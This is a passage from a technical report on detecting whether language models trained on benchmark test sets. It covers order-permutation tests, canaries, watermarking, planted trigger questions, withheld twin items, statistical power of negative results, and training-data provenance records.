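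Comparing a published text with drafts that were equally likely to be published can still wrongly suggest that a model trained on the text, because publication affects what other pages say. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the Leo Osborne version, because Wikipedia and many other pages mention Harry Potter. This problem is somewhat smaller for test sets, because few people write about individual benchmark questions, and a page that quotes one in full would count as a copy under most matching rules.

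The argument shows that the false positive rate is unknown, not that it is high. Comparisons with other models can still be informative. The Polish models were informative for LLM Dataset Inference, but only because their developers had disclosed what each one trained on.

An auditor can bound the false positive rate without retraining any model if the test's randomness comes from the publisher's choice of data instead of from training. Suppose the publisher draws *x* at random from a set *X* of equally likely alternatives and publishes only *x*. The auditor later ranks all the alternatives by the model's loss and reports exposure if *x* is among the *k* lowest. If the draw did not influence the model's training, *x* is equally likely to hold any rank, so the false positive rate is at most *k*/|*X*| for any model.

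### The order of the items

In many benchmarks, the order of the items is already a random draw. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, call a dataset exchangeable if every ordering of its items was equally probable. A model that never trained on such a dataset has no systematic tendency to assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. A model that did train on it may have memorised which item follows which.

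The simplest version is a permutation test. The auditor joins the items in their published order, obtains the model's log-probability for the whole sequence, and repeats this for *m* random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a higher log-probability) / (*m* + 1).

If the model assigns the published order a higher log-probability than all of 99 shuffles, p is 0.01. Reaching 10⁻¹¹ this way would take about a hundred billion shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also propose a test that needs less computation. They cut the file into about 50 shards of neighbouring items and, for each shard, subtract the average log-probability of its shuffled versions from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. The published order only has to score higher than the average shuffle, not nearly all of them, but the t-test's error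 rate is guaranteed only for large samples.

Oren and colleagues tried their sharded test on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they trained on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, with ten test sets of 500 to 1,533 items mixed in. It detected all seven sets that occurred 10 or more times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower, but missed all three that occurred once. In a further experiment with fewer copies, it detected around half of the sets that occurred two to four times.

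A positive result from a test of example order is evidence that the model trained on a particular file, which neither CoDeC nor LLM Dataset Inference could show. A model can learn the style of GSM8K from the train split, but it can learn the order of the test split only from a source that reproduces that order.

The guarantee depends on the order being random. When Oren and colleagues tested MMLU, which consists of 57 files, they set aside 14 because the test flagged them for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for BioMedLM, which trained only on biomedical literature. Those files were presumably not in random order. A file might, for example, have numbered questions or near-duplicates next to each other. Benchmark creators could prevent this by shuffling their items before release and stating that they did.

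The auditor also has to account for the number of tests. When Oren and colleagues tested four ordinary models on eight benchmarks, the lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on the science questions of ARC-Easy. That is only just significant after correcting for 31 tests, and they advise caution about it.

This method works only if the items appeared together during training. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning normally treat each item as a separate example and shuffle the examples, so a model can train on a whole benchmark late in development without seeing the items in their published order.

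### Marks placed before release

A benchmark's creator can avoid relying on the order by adding a random mark to the file before publishing it. The simplest is a canary, a meaningless random string. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a news provider attaches a random nine-digit number to each article. If the model's loss on the real number is among the lowest 1 percent of its losses on all possible numbers, the auditor can report exposure with a false positive rate of 1 percent. The publisher should hide the string from human readers, for instance in a web page's code, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. But a single string at the top of a benchmark file is easily lost when someone copies only the questions.

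In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) watermark the questions themselves. A language model rewords each question. At every step, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called "green", and the program raises the probability of those tokens. In one reworded physics question, "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", 73 percent of the tokens are green.

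To test a model, the auditor feeds it the reworded questions and records its most likely token at each position. About half of a clean model's predictions should be green, because nothing in its training data depended on the key. A model that has memorised the questions will predict green tokens slightly more often. In one run, 53 percent of about 47,000 predictions were green. The standard deviation under chance is 0.5/√47,000, or about 0.23 percentage points, so the 3-point excess is 13 standard deviations, and p is about 10⁻³⁹.

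Sander and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens and replaced a few of the 10,000 training batches with watermarked benchmark questions and answers. The table gives the p-value and, in brackets, the gain in percentage points when they asked the questions in a different format than in training.

| Batches of benchmark data | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
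|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (+5.1) |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (+9.5) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ (+9.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+10.2) |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² (+18.2) | below 10⁻¹² (+24.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+23.5) |

The test therefore gave the strongest evidence where contamination had raised the score most, and for the same gain the evidence was stronger on larger benchmarks. However, the rewording model garbled some questions, especially mathematical ones, and mathematics and code leave little room for different wording. A developer can also weaken the mark by rewording the questions again, or avoid it by training only on the answers, with the questions as context.

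A p-value of 0.001 means that one in a thousand clean models, those that have not trained on the benchmark, would give a result at least this extreme. Sander and colleagues make the common mistake of describing the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is clean. If an auditor uses a threshold of 0.001 to test a thousand clean models and one contaminated one, they should expect about one false alarm, so a flagged model may be as likely to be clean as contaminated.

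Both the order test and the watermark test need token probabilities, or at least the model's top prediction at every position of a given text. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) needs only the model's ordinary answers. It adds multiple-choice questions to the test file that contain an odd phrase, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", and marks a randomly chosen option as correct. A model that trains on the file learns to give that option whenever the phrase appears. After one pass over such a file, Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the planted option for 97.5 percent of the marked questions, up from 9.2 percent.

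A single phrase is not enough, because a model that always picks B when unsure will match a planted B by chance. With one phrase on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, two of the five clean models matched the pattern. Cheng and colleagues therefore use several phrases, draw an option for each independently, and count a match if the model's most common answer to the questions with that phrase is the planted one. For a clean model, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. With eight phrases and ten options, the probability of at least seven matches is

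8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in 1.4 million. All five contaminated models matched seven or eight of the eight phrases on MMLU-Pro, and no clean model matched more than one.

Patterns were harder to plant in open-ended instructions, where the "options" were opening phrases such as "I love questions like this!" Llama-2 matched only four of eight there, even after training on the file. By the same formula, a clean model would do this about 0.5 percent of the time.

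DyePack requires a benchmark to contain deliberately wrong answers, which other users must exclude from scoring. If the creator tells everyone which questions these are, developers can remove them too. Like watermarks, the method does not help with GSM8K or any other benchmark that is already public. Cheng and colleagues present it as a tool for future benchmarks.

### A randomly withheld twin

Instead of marking the test, its creator can write more items than necessary, publish a random selection and keep the rest private. The withheld items are of exactly the same kind as the published ones, so they show how the model treats such questions when it has not trained on them. LLM Dataset Inference requires this comparison set, which MMLU and DROP did not provide.

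The test has to suit the way the random selection was made. Random division did not prevent false positives on the blog posts, where the t-test treated passages from the same post as independent. An auditor could instead repeatedly reassign whole posts to the two sets at random, rerun the entire procedure each time, and see how unusual the original result is. That would restore the guarantee, though probably with less power.

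Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, create a twin for each item. A language model produces several reworded versions of every question, each with a different watermark key. The creator publishes one version at random and withholds the others. For question *i*, the auditor calculates

*d*ᵢ = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the withheld versions,

and uses a paired t-test to check whether the average *d* is below zero. Pairing removes the differences in difficulty between questions, which would otherwise hide a small effect.

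The same process should produce all the versions. Some earlier methods compared a human-written question with a machine-made rewording, but language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-made text whether or not they trained on it. Rastogi and colleagues found that a classifier that only counts words could tell human questions from rewordings on four of five benchmarks (AUC above 0.8), but did no better than chance at telling apart rewordings made with different keys.

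STAMP continued training a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens that contained each published question once. It detected all four benchmarks, with p-values from 7 × 10⁻⁴ for MMLU to 7 × 10⁻⁶ for GSM8K. Without watermarks the p-values rose to between 0.001 and 0.02, and without pairing only GSM8K was still significant. LLM Dataset Inference detected two of the four benchmarks when the published questions were compared with other unseen questions, and none when they were compared with the withheld rewordings.

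Detecting a single copy is impressive because Oren and colleagues could not, although the two experiments are not directly comparable. The questions appeared in a short final stage of the Pythia model's training, and much more training afterwards might have made the copy undetectable.

Rastogi and colleagues also ran their test on the kind of case where CoDeC failed. They took questions that the contaminated model had not trained on, from the same benchmarks as the questions it had trained on, and reworded them with the same public keys. The p-values were between 0.15 and 0.56, so familiarity with a benchmark's style or with a watermark did not produce a false positive.

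### Measuring inflation instead of exposure

A second version of a test can also show whether a score is too high, whatever the cause. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination as performance on a benchmark that does not carry over to a similar one, the reference benchmark. This can be a reworded copy, new questions of the same kind written by GPT-4 Turbo, or an existing benchmark for the same skill.

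The reference may be easier or harder than the original, so Dekoninck and colleagues run about 20 other models on both and fit a curve *H* that converts a score on the reference into the expected score on the original. The estimated inflation is

δ = actual score on the original − *H*(score on the reference).

In their illustration, a model that scores 60 percent on the reference is expected to score 37 percent on the original. It actually scores 72 percent, so δ is 35 points. They obtain a p-value by repeatedly resampling both the questions and the comparison models.

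In a controlled experiment with 61 models fine-tuned on benchmark questions or rewordings of them, ConStat detected inflation in 60 when the reference consisted of new questions. Its estimates also closely followed the real inflation, measured on the held-out half of each benchmark (*r*² = 0.94).

But because the reference was not drawn at random from the same pool as the original, other differences between the two can also produce a positive result. Microsoft's Phi-2 appeared to have a GSM8K score inflated by 36 points when the reference was MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this is largely due to the difference in format. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, whereas MathQA, as they ran it, required the model to choose an answer immediately, which would hurt a small model trained to reason step by step.

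Mistral-7B illustrates the difference between an inflated score and exposure to the test set. ConStat estimated that the model's GSM8K score was 8 points too high (p = 0.0015), yet the order test on the same benchmark gave p = 0.51. The model might have trained on shuffled or reworded test problems, which the order test would miss. It might also have trained on a lot of material that resembles GSM8K, or GPT-4 Turbo's new questions might have differed from the originals in a way that was particularly difficult for this model. ConStat's result is a reason to distrust the score in the first two cases, but only the first would contradict a claim that the developer excluded the test split.

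### Reproducing text that nobody could guess

All these methods except ConStat rely on a random draw before release. For text that is already public, the best evidence is a model that reproduces a long and distinctive passage. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another ranking test. If the auditor tries |*P*| prompts and there are |*U*| equally plausible outputs, then

FPR ≲ |*P*| / |*U*|.

Suppose a passage of 50 tokens had just two plausible choices for each token. There would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible passages, so the chance of producing the right one in 15 attempts would be around 10⁻¹⁴. In reality nobody can count the plausible outputs, and they are never equally likely, so this calculation is only a rough guide to what makes good evidence. The passage should be long and hard to predict, and the prompts should be few and reveal little of it.

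OpenAI applied this kind of test to SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks, after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the reference fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. One judge model rated how much new information each answer contained, another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the strongest cases. The published examples identify individual tasks, so behavioural evidence can be more specific than CoDeC's scores.

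The three main examples are not equally strong, though.

- **GPT-5.2** received a task's ID and part of its description, that Django should not query the database when the username is missing. It produced the condition in the reference fix, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the lines at a different point in the function. A good programmer could also have guessed much of the condition from the description.
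- **Claude Opus 4.5** received an ID and a short summary of a change to Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the right file and function and reproduced a two-line comment and the four lines of code below it. That is very hard to guess. But the fix *deleted* those lines, so they were part of Astropy's code before the fix, and the model could have learned them without seeing the fix at all.
- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task's ID. It described the bug, in which Django accepted usernames ending in a line break, and gave the corrected pattern and the line numbers. The correction is short and fairly obvious once the bug is known, but nobody could infer the bug from the ID. This is the best of the three as evidence of exposure to a specific task.

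OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. Chen and colleagues had human experts reveal each issue to a model piece by piece and judge whether its answers contained details the experts had not yet given. They found that every model recalled the fix or its tests on more than 18 percent of tasks. Running the same procedure on a benchmark that should have leaked less is a useful check. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, none of which included a complete fix.

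### The solution or the benchmark file

The fixes were public before the benchmark existed, so even perfect recall of one does not prove that a model trained on the SWE-bench file. Linking a task ID to its fix doesn't prove this either. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that the benchmark's creators collected its tasks from merged pull requests, which are code changes that a project has accepted. The number in "django__django-11099" is the pull request number, so Gemini could have learned the link from GitHub. The audit therefore provides good evidence of exposure to some of the *solutions*, which contradicts an exclusion claim only if the claim's matching rule covers source material.

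In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) tried to separate memory of the tasks from familiarity with the projects. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only a project's name and a bug report, and asked which file needed to change. The models named the right file for 60 to 76 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, 57 to 71 percent of other SWE-bench tasks, and 50 to 68 percent of mostly newer bugs in the same projects. On seven other popular projects, no model reached 53 percent.

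Familiarity with the twelve projects seems to explain a good part of this, since the models did fairly well on bugs outside the benchmark. Liang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap on SWE-bench Verified to memory of the specific tasks. They may be right, but human reviewers chose those 500 tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which could make the right file easier to identify.

To prove exposure to the benchmark file itself, an auditor would need to get the model to produce something that appears only in that file. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, might work. The original pull request fixed three bugs, but the SWE-bench description covers only one of them. If a model given the task's ID recalled all three bugs, it could have learned them from GitHub. If it consistently recalled only the one in the benchmark, and did the same for other tasks where the two sources differ,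 the benchmark file or a copy of it would be the more likely source.

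## What a negative statistical result rules out

When a developer reports "no evidence of contamination", the model may be clean or the test may be too weak to detect exposure. For example, LLM Dataset Inference missed more than half of the known exposures in the comparison by Zarzecki and colleagues. To interpret a negative result, a reader needs to know the test's power, which is how often it detects exposure when exposure has occurred.

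### How much a negative result should change the odds

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model trained on a test set, and the test has a false positive rate of 5 percent. After a negative result, the chance is

Pr(exposed | negative) = 0.2 × (1 − power) / [0.2 × (1 − power) + 0.8 × 0.95].

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being contaminated before testing, and the test has a 5 percent false positive rate. If the test's power is 80 percent, a negative result lowers the chance of contamination to 0.04/0.80, or 5 percent. If the power is only 20 percent, the chance falls to 0.16/0.92, or 17 percent, and the reader has learned very little. A test with 5 percent power flags contaminated and clean models equally often, so the chance stays at 20 percent.

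If LLM Dataset Inference had the same error rates on a new model as in that comparison, a negative result would lower the 20 percent to 13 percent. But a method's power also depends on the benchmark's size, how many of its items leaked, and how strong a trace they left in the model.

### How many items have to leak

A model may have trained on only some of a benchmark's questions, for instance because a filter removed most but not all copies. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) calculates how large that share must be for a test to detect the contamination.

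Let α be the fraction of items that the model trained on. The auditor measures something for each item, such as its loss. The results follow a distribution *P*₀ for clean items and *P*₁ for exposed ones, so a randomly chosen item follows the mixture

*Q* = (1 − α)*P*₀ + α*P*₁.

If *P*₀ and *P*₁ are identical, exposure left no trace in what the auditor can observe, and testing more items doesn't help. Shihab and colleagues express the difference between the two as the separability ρ, where

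ρ² = E₀[(*P*₁(*y*)/*P*₀(*y*) − 1)²]

and the average runs over clean items. They prove that for any test on *m* independent items,

power ≤ false positive rate + ½√[(1 + α²ρ²)^*m* − 1].

When the last term is small, it is roughly ½αρ√*m*, so detectability depends on the product of α, ρ and the square root of *m*. If 5 percent of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems leaked and ρ is 0.2, no test of these measurements with a 5 percent false positive rate can have more than about 24 percent power.

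In practice nobody knows *P*₀ and *P*₁ exactly, and most detectors produce one score per item. For a given score, the corresponding quantity is its efficacy,

*e* = |average score of exposed items − average score of clean items| / standard deviation for clean items,

which is never larger than ρ. An efficacy of 0.2 means that exposure moves an item's score by a fifth of a standard deviation on average. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56.

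The smallest detectable fraction follows in a few steps. If the model trained on a fraction α of the items, the expected average score moves by α*e* standard deviations. The standard error of an average over *m* independent items is 1/√*m* standard deviations, so the average moves by α*e*√*m* standard errors. A one-sided test with 5 percent false positives reports exposure when the average is more than 1.645 standard errors from the clean value. To pass that threshold 80 percent of the time, the expected average has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, which makes 2.486 in total. Therefore

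α ≈ 2.486 / (*e*√*m*).

The table shows the results of this formula for three benchmarks. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions. An entry of "None" means the test would not reach 80 percent power even if the model had trained on every item.

| Efficacy | GSM8K test split (1,319) | SWE-bench Verified (500) | GPQA Diamond (198) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68% | none | none |
| 0.2 | 34% | 56% | 88% |
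| 0.5 | 14% | 22% | 35% |
| 1.0 | 7% | 11% | 18% |

With an efficacy of 0.2, the test would therefore reliably detect training only if the model had trained on at least about 450 GSM8K problems, or 175 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. With an efficacy of 0.1, it would fail to detect training on all of GPQA Diamond more than half the time.

The smallest detectable effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, so enlarging a benchmark helps slowly. A test would need more than 60,000 items to detect exposure of 5 percent of them at an efficacy of 0.2. Ruling out a leak of the whole benchmark is much easier, and for GSM8K an efficacy of 0.07 is enough.

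These figures assume that the auditor knows the clean average exactly. Usually they have to estimate it from *n* comparison items, and *m* in the formula then becomes 1/(1/*m* + 1/*n*). With 250 comparison problems, the number Shihab and colleagues used in their main tests, the 1,319 GSM8K problems give the test only as much power as 210 would if the clean average were known, so the smallest detectable fraction at an efficacy of 0.2 rises from 34 to 86 percent.

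### How strong a trace exposure leaves

Shihab and colleagues measured efficacy by continuing to train a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on text that contained four copies of each of 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark. The best score had an efficacy of 0.74 when the copies were verbatim, 0.34 when their words were reordered, and 0.15 when the model saw only the answers. With these efficacies, the smallest detectable fractions on GSM8K would be 9, 20 and 46 percent.

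They then repeated the experiment with five random seeds and compared each model with one that had continued training without the questions. The effects of verbatim copies and paraphrases were still clear, but the effect of the answers alone disappeared. The 0.15 had come from a difference between the two sets of questions that existed without any exposure. In this experiment, a negative result would have given no evidence about whether a model had trained on the answers.

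Four copies near the end of training are a fairly easy case. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of a single copy in a realistic training run. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts, matching the two documents in each pair for source, length and difficulty. They randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data. They then reran the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, replacing some of the original text with the chosen documents. The Allen Institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order apart from these replacements, served as the control.

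When the model trained on one copy of a document it had not seen before, that document's average log-probability per token rose by 0.022 more than its held-out partner's. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs. The effect is therefore quite consistent, but an auditor who has only the finished model can barely detect it. The loss had an AUC of 0.519, Min-K% 0.527, and the best score that needed no second model 0.566. If the scores are normally distributed, these AUCs correspond to efficacies of roughly 0.07, 0.10 and 0.23. For scores of this kind, the top two rows of the table are the realistic ones after a single exposure. Benchmark questions may behave differently, and curated mathematics in particular seems easier to detect.

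Comparing the model with a reference model that did not train on the documents greatly reduces the number of matched pairs a test needs. With the Allen Institute's run as the reference, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 pairs for 80 percent power at a 5 percent false positive rate. They needed 14 with a run on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the public checkpoint from before mid-training, the only one of these references an outsider could easily get. These numbers hold only if the model trained on every document in the suspect set. If it trained on only a tenth of them, the formula implies that the auditor needs about a hundred times as many pairs.

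More copies make detection easier. In the same experiment, the effect on arXiv papers grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. Using the exact reference and a 1 percent false positive rate, Banaei and colleagues could identify 6 percent of individual papers after one copy, 14 percent after two, 41 percent after four and 79 percent after eight. The percentages for the higher counts are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs.

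Copies from pretraining seem to leave much less of a trace. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) counted how often sentences from six novels occur in the public pretraining corpora of OLMo 2 and Pythia. It then tested whether OLMo 2's loss could distinguish these sentences from unseen ones, most of which differed from a real sentence by one word. The AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999, so it didn't rise with the number of copies over this range. Only famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, reached 0.83.

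Even the small advantage of the real sentences probably did not come from memorization, since a novelist's own word tends to fit better than a substitute. Nik Khah therefore also compared two models' losses on the same sentence. Within each novel, the model whose corpus contained more copies had a slightly lower loss (rank correlation −0.08). The sentences were 10 to 16 words long, and longer passages might show a larger effect. Still, a benchmark question that appeared on a few dozen web pages early in training could easily go unnoticed.

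Detectors that examine a model's internals have not solved the problem so far. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, cites tests of several detectors on models that researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. The best one, which used the model's internal activations, had an AUC of 0.54 after one copy and 0.52 after two. Braun then built a more careful detector of this type and tested it on models trained 7 or 50 times on questions from PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. It found no contamination in either case. The order test by Oren and colleagues did work at ten or more copies, so a negative result from one kind of detector doesn't imply that others would find nothing.

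### Where the formula failed

An auditor can also use the formula to calculate how many items to test. Shihab and colleagues checked such sample sizes and report that they were too small. They trained a small model on a random half of a collection of texts, then measured the efficacy on some texts from the collection. They did this for twelve combinations of model and collection, nine of which passed their validity checks. For those nine, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 for detecting exposure of a fifth of the items with 80 percent power, but the actual power ranged from 1 to 74 percent.

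The efficacies were usually similar when the researchers remeasured them on other texts. A more likely cause is that the average of a few dozen scores does not follow a bell curve closely enough, and that their significance test was somewhat conservative. They did not separate these two effects. The formula was more accurate in the SQuAD experiment with verbatim copies. It gave a required size of 208 to 371 items, and the test reached 80 percent power at 256 or 512, although the researchers tried only sizes that doubled each time. The GSM8K column of the table is therefore probably a reasonable approximation, but it is safer to treat all of these fractions as a best case.

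Simulation gave better sample sizes than the formula. The auditor draws scores at random from texts with known exposure, runs the actual test on them many times, and increases the sample size until the test detects exposure often enough. In eight of the nine channels, the resulting sample sizes gave the test 79 to 92 percent power. In the ninth, the simulation never reached the target, so it produced no recommended size. The formula gave a size of 22 items for that channel, at which the test had 1 percent power.

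Shihab and colleagues also propose a certificate, a lower bound on α, the fraction of items that leaked. The bound is correct at least 95 percent of the time whatever the distribution of the scores. In their experiments it was always zero, which gave the auditor no information because a lower bound of zero is correct however many items leaked. To certify that 10 or 20 percent had leaked, they would have needed between about 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group.

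In six earlier channels, the exposed and clean texts came from different collections. The formula predicted power well there, but a classifier that saw only the text could tell the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.95. The "efficacy" in these channels may have been mostly a difference in subject and style. An auditor who mistook it for a measure of how strongly the model had memorized the texts would greatly overestimate the test's power and trust a negative result too much.

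The theory also assumes that training on some items does not change the scores of others, but Banaei and colleagues found that it does. ArXiv papers left out of training still gained 0.042 in log-probability per token because the model had trained on many other arXiv papers. Being in the training data added a further 0.023. The auditor therefore has to measure clean scores on the audited model, using unseen items of the same kind, rather than borrow them from another model.

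For a closed model, an outsider usually doesn't know of any items the model trained on, and so can't measure the efficacy. They can only show how the smallest detectable fraction varies with the assumed efficacy, as in the table above.

### Whether later training hides the evidence

Much of the trace fades as training continues. Banaei and colleagues scored their documents at 24 points during mid-training. Documents from the first 4,000 of the nearly 24,000 updates kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end. Yet they were about as detectable in the final model as documents from near the end, because the learning rate was higher early on and the initial effect was larger. The fading and the larger initial effect happened to cancel out under this learning-rate schedule, but may not under another.

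Post-training weakened the evidence only moderately. After supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, 89 percent of the average effect of one copy remained. The AUC with the exact reference fell from 0.767 to 0.697 because the effect varied more between documents. By the same formula, the number of pairs needed for 80 percent power would rise from 13 to about 21. These figures come from a favourable comparison, since Banaei and colleagues put the reference model through identical post-training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports that detectors can lose the signal of contaminated fine-tuning after further reinforcement learning, even though the model has not forgotten the questions.

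The effect of contamination on scores can fade during pretraining and return after post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) gave four small models 25 billion tokens of additional pretraining, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items in the first 2 billion. The contaminated models' scores rose sharply at first but ended close to those of clean models. The researchers then trained both groups on the benchmarks' clean train splits, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The contaminated models pulled ahead again, by more than 2 percentage points in nearly every case and by up to 4. The individual gaps are uncertain because the error bars do not cover variation between training runs, but gaps appeared in both model families.

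After supervised fine-tuning, the advantage was limited to the contaminated benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, part of it carried over to GSM-Plus, a set of modified GSM8K problems, and to a separate coding benchmark. A developer who compared the base models would have found almost no inflation and might have concluded that the leak no longer mattered. Kocyigit and Yildirim therefore recommend auditing models after post-training. Such an audit can't replace one of the base model, because the statistical trace may be easier to find before post-training, even though the effect on the score is easier to find afterwards.

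### What a negative report should contain

A report of a negative result should first state which version of the model the auditor tested, on which split, and with what access. It should give the number of independent items, counting near-duplicate or repeated questions as one. It should also give the size and origin of the clean comparison set, and the result of a check that a classifier without access to the model can't distinguish that set from the benchmark.

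The auditor should then give the false positive rate and the smallest exposure that the test would have detected with, say, 80 percent power. The auditor should specify both the fraction of items exposed and the kind of exposure, such as four verbatim copies late in training, because the efficacy for verbatim copies is weak evidence of the efficacy for paraphrases or answers. Braun similarly recommends reporting a detection floor, the smallest number of copies that the test can reliably find. If the auditor measured the efficacy on another model or assumed a value, they should say so and show the result for several values.

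A method can guarantee few false positives and still miss many training texts. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares each suspect text with texts that the model is known not to have seen, and returns a list of probable training texts. The method limits the expected share of wrong entries on the list, but not the number of training texts missing from it, so the list can be empty even if the model trained on many of the suspect texts. When Banaei and colleagues used a similar procedure with a 5 percent limit and their main score, it identified no documents, even when the model had trained on half of the candidates.

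For GSM8K, a usable report might state that the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting exposure if the model had trained on at least 34 percent of the 1,319 test problems, assuming an efficacy of 0.2 and a very large comparison set. A reader could then work out that the test would have missed the exposure about half the time if the model had trained on 300 of the problems. If the model had also memorised the answers to those 300, a true score of 70 percent would have risen to about 77 percent.

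## The argument from provenance, and whether the training record is complete

A negative statistical result can only limit how much of a benchmark a model is likely to have trained on. Training records could in principle rule out exposure altogether. Zarzecki and colleagues therefore call transparent provenance "the most reliable basis for benchmark-integrity claims" and recommend statistical tests as complementary evidence. They don't set out the argument behind this view, but it needs four premises:

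1. The record of a training run lists every text that updated the model's weights.
2. A search of that record, under the stated matching rule, would find any copy of an item in the split.
3. The recorded run produced the weights that the developer released.
4. The search found no copies.

If the training record is complete and belongs to this model, it contains every copy of the split that the model trained on. The search found no copies, so if it finds every copy in the record, the model did not train on the split under that matching rule.

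A reader who has seen the empty search result and is 95 percent sure of each of the other three premises can be at least 85 percent sure of the conclusion, because the chance that any of the three is false is at most 15 percent (3 × 0.05). The right figure is probably higher, because a gap in the record may not contain any test items.

This argument still works if the record includes texts the model never trained on. If a developer searches everything it ever collected and finds no copy of the evaluation set, it doesn't matter which of those texts the training run used. Proving that a model did train on the set requires a more exact record. For example, the Olmo 3 team removed GSM8K from its candidate mid-training data, so finding GSM8K in the candidate data would not have shown that the released model trained on it.

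### Why a search can tell similar splits apart

The detectors failed on single splits because they measure how closely test items resemble the training data. A search of the training record looks for the specific test problems, so its result doesn't depend on how familiar the model is with the style of GSM8K.

A search is also just as effective when the leak is small or happened early in training. It can match a single copy of one problem, even if the model later trained on trillions of tokens and no detector could find a trace of that problem. The search also returns a list of the matching items, so if 12 of the 1,319 test problems turn up, the developer can score the model on the other 1,307.

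Medical images provide a clear example. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares training sets and benchmarks for models that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Many of these slides come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive whose barcodes identify the institution, patient and slide. In a benchmark called WSI-VQA, the train and test splits share no patients, but every institution in the test split also appears in the train split. Slides from one institution look alike because they share staining and scanners, and both image models examined in the paper represented them as more similar. A detector that measures familiarity might well confuse the two splits, whereas the barcodes separate them immediately.

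Text rarely comes with barcodes. Even in this audit, the researchers had to leave out image collections without patient or slide identifiers.

### What different records can answer

"Provenance" can refer to anything from a complete published corpus to a paragraph on a company's website. The table compares what such records can show about a single split.

| Record | What an auditor can learn | What remains open |
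|---|---|---|
| Published corpus | Which test items occur in it, and how often | Whether the developer left anything out |
| Search service run by the developer | Whether a submitted item has a match | Whether the answers are correct and cover all the data |
| Manifest of file hashes | Whether a file the auditor already has is on the list | Copies in any other file or format |
| List of named datasets | Whether the benchmark is on the list | Which split the developer used, and copies inside other datasets |
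| Licensing and purchase records | Which sources the developer acquired or had permission to use | What those sources contained, and which parts the developer used |
| Narrative summary | What general kinds of data the developer used | Almost everything about a single split |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, but changing a single character produces a completely different one. An auditor with only the manifest could discover that a developer had included the official GSM8K test file unchanged. They could not discover the test questions inside a web page, or in a version of the file with different spacing. A manifest is much more useful to someone who can also see the files, because they can check that the files match it.

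Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, similarly distinguish documents that describe the data from access to the data itself. They conclude that checking for evaluation examples requires at least "membership access", in which someone submits a document and learns whether the training data includes it. They consider a description of the developer's data processing enough for a general assurance that training and test data don't overlap. Such a description may include the fourth premise, that the developer searched and found nothing, but readers still have to trust that the search was good enough and covered all the data.

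A licence can show that a developer was allowed to use a source, but not which items the source contained or which of them the developer used. If a company licenses the archive of a homework-help site, the contract won't list the benchmark questions that students pasted into the site. Permission to use a benchmark also doesn't show whether a model is contaminated. OpenAI released GSM8K under the MIT licence, which allows developers to train on the test split.

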